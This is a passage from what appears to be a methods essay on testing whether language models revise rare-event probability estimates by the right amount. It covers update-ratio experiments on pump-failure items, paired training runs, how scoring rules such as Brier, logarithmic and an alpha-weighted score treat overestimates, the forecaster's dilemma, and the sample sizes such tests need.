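Averaging repeated answers won't remove this error. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked two models from different companies to estimate the effects of various factors in statistical problems. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and models, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Hobor and colleagues brought most intervals close to the intended 95% coverage by widening them according to past errors, though this requires similar questions with known answers. A researcher could report one update ratio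 for the stated range, to show whether the system's update is consistent with that range, and another for the widened range, to show whether the update is reasonable given how often the system's ranges are wrong.

As a further check, experimenters can infer the range from how the system reacts to uneventful evidence. Suppose they tell fresh copies that engineers watched pumps for a total of 1,000 days without a failure. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 should fall to 1 in 2,000 under a gamma prior worth one event, but only to 1 in 1,100 under a prior worth ten. A system that makes the smaller revision should raise its estimate by just 10% after one failure. If it doubles the estimate instead, it treats failures and quiet days inconsistently, whether or not its stated range was right.

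Li and colleagues used a similar method to measure how many coin flips a model's belief was worth. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a record of 64 flips was worth 20 to 53 flips when written out, and 9 to 151 when summarised as a count. The question's wording also changed the result. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, the same evidence was worth 58 to 67 flips in either form. Experiments should therefore keep the wording fixed and test models with and without written reasoning.

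The best way to handle unstable priors is to include items with a long record, because the prior then has little effect on the estimate. After ten failures in 10,000 pump-days, another failure should raise the estimate by only about 10%, so a large jump is clearly an overreaction.

### Comparing training runs

To test how a model learns from an event during training, the researcher trains two copies of the original model on the same texts in the same order, except that one text is a report of a pump failure for the first copy and an equally long report of a quiet day for the second. The original model's range for the failure rate determines how far the estimate should move. After training, the researcher asks both copies for the failure rate without mentioning the event.

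One document may have less effect than random variation between runs, so the experiment needs several pairs of runs with different random orders. More pairs, with 10 and 100 copies of the report, would show how far repeating the report has the same effect as reporting additional failures. Questions about other machines would show whether the effect spreads to unrelated topics, as it did when a text about joy changed a model's answers about the colour of sand.

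Asking each version about pump failures would work better than counting how often it writes about them. When an output is rare enough, ordinary sampling will almost certainly give an estimate of zero (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*).

Li and colleagues suggest another comparison for future work, in which one model is trained on individual outcomes and a second directly on a probability, until both give the same estimate. Researchers would then give both models contradictory evidence and test whether it changes the two estimates by the same amount.

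### Why ordinary scores miss the error

Most forecasting tests score accuracy and don't measure how much forecasts are revised, and the Brier score can give little penalty to overestimates of rare events. A forecast of 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier score, less than the 0.0001 added by a forecast of 51% when the true probability is 50%.

The logarithmic score penalizes the tenfold overestimate about 34 times as much as the trivial error. But a single forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

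Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score for very small probabilities that stays finite at zero. It penalises the same proportional error about equally whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The parameter α controls whether the score penalises overestimates or underestimates more. The table compares a forecast that is ten times too high (1%) with one that is ten times too low (0.01%) when the true probability is 0.1%.

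| Score | Cost of the high forecast relative to the low one |
|---|---|
| Brier | 100 times as much |
| Logarithmic | 4.8 times as much |
| Parulekar and Liu, α = 1.5 | About the same |
| Parulekar and Liu, α = 2 | About a fifth as much |

The choice of α can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce particular words. Their own method generally did best when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate did best when the score penalized underestimates more. A researcher should therefore choose α before seeing the results. The score also requires the true probability, so it suits items whose probability can be calculated better than forecasts of real events.

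Another scoring rule, described in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026), is unsuitable for this purpose. In its yes-or-no version, the score depends only on whether the forecast is above the base rate and whether the event happens. With a base rate of 0.1%, forecasts of 0.2% and 50% always get the same score.

Errors in recording outcomes can make an overestimate look correct. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated system that decides how forecasting questions turned out. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly at random, an event with a true rate of 0.1% will appear to happen in about 1.1% of cases, and a forecast of 1% will score better than the correct forecast of 0.1%.

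### Scoring only the disasters

Scoring only the cases in which an event happened rewards alarmism, because false alarms in the other cases don't count. On the days when a pump fails, a forecast of 1% scores better than one of 0.1%, and a forecast of 100% scores better than both.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the problem with simulated data. One forecaster made the best possible predictions, and another added 2.5 to each one. Over all cases, their mean squared errors were 0.67 and 6.96. But on the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the exaggerated forecasts seemed better.

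In public debate, people often select cases by their outcome. Lerch and colleagues note that after the 2008 financial crisis, people credited the economists who had predicted it with superior ability. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect this treatment have a reason to exaggerate. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring every case, or by selecting cases by the forecast instead, such as every day on which it was above 1%.

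### How many cases are needed?

Telling a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 takes about 10,000 trials, which would produce an average of 10 events at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one. A researcher who concludes that the rate is higher after seeing 16 or more events will be wrong about 5% of the time if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and right about 84% of the time if it is 2 in 1,000. With only 1,000 trials, the chance of seeing no events is 37% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one, so the result would often be useless.

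Smaller differences take far more data to detect. With similar error rates, distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1.1 in 1,000 would take about 640,000 trials, so it is impractical to use real outcomes to check whether one more failure should have raised an estimate by 10%.

The update ratio avoids this problem because the researcher calculates the correct revision. The experiment still needs enough answers to average out random variation. Suppose a model's answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. On the item that requires a doubling, about 8 answers to each prompt would give an 80% chance of distinguishing an update ratio of 2 from a ratio of 1. The item that requires a 10% rise would need about 430 answers to each prompt. The experiment also needs many different items, because repeated answers to one item can share the same error.

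### Do the test items resemble real use?

The pump items are artificial. They specify that the failure rate is constant and that engineers chose the pump before it failed, but news reports rarely give such information. A model that updates correctly on pumps may still overreact to a plane crash because it misjudges which crashes are comparable or assumes that something has changed. It may also do well on the pump items only because the numbers make them look like statistics exercises.

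A simulated world that can be rerun many times from the same point offers a more realistic test with known answers. Researchers could add a rare disaster to a report on a simulated city, then calculate the new probabilities from the runs in which that disaster happened. This takes a lot of computing, because if the disaster happens in 1 of every 1,000 runs, collecting 100 runs that include it requires about 100,000 runs in total.

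Tests on past forecasts could then show whether the results carry over to real events. If models with high update ratios on the artificial pump items also revise their real forecasts too much, the items are useful for predicting how a model will react to the news. If the two are unrelated, good performance on the items is little help in predicting that reaction.
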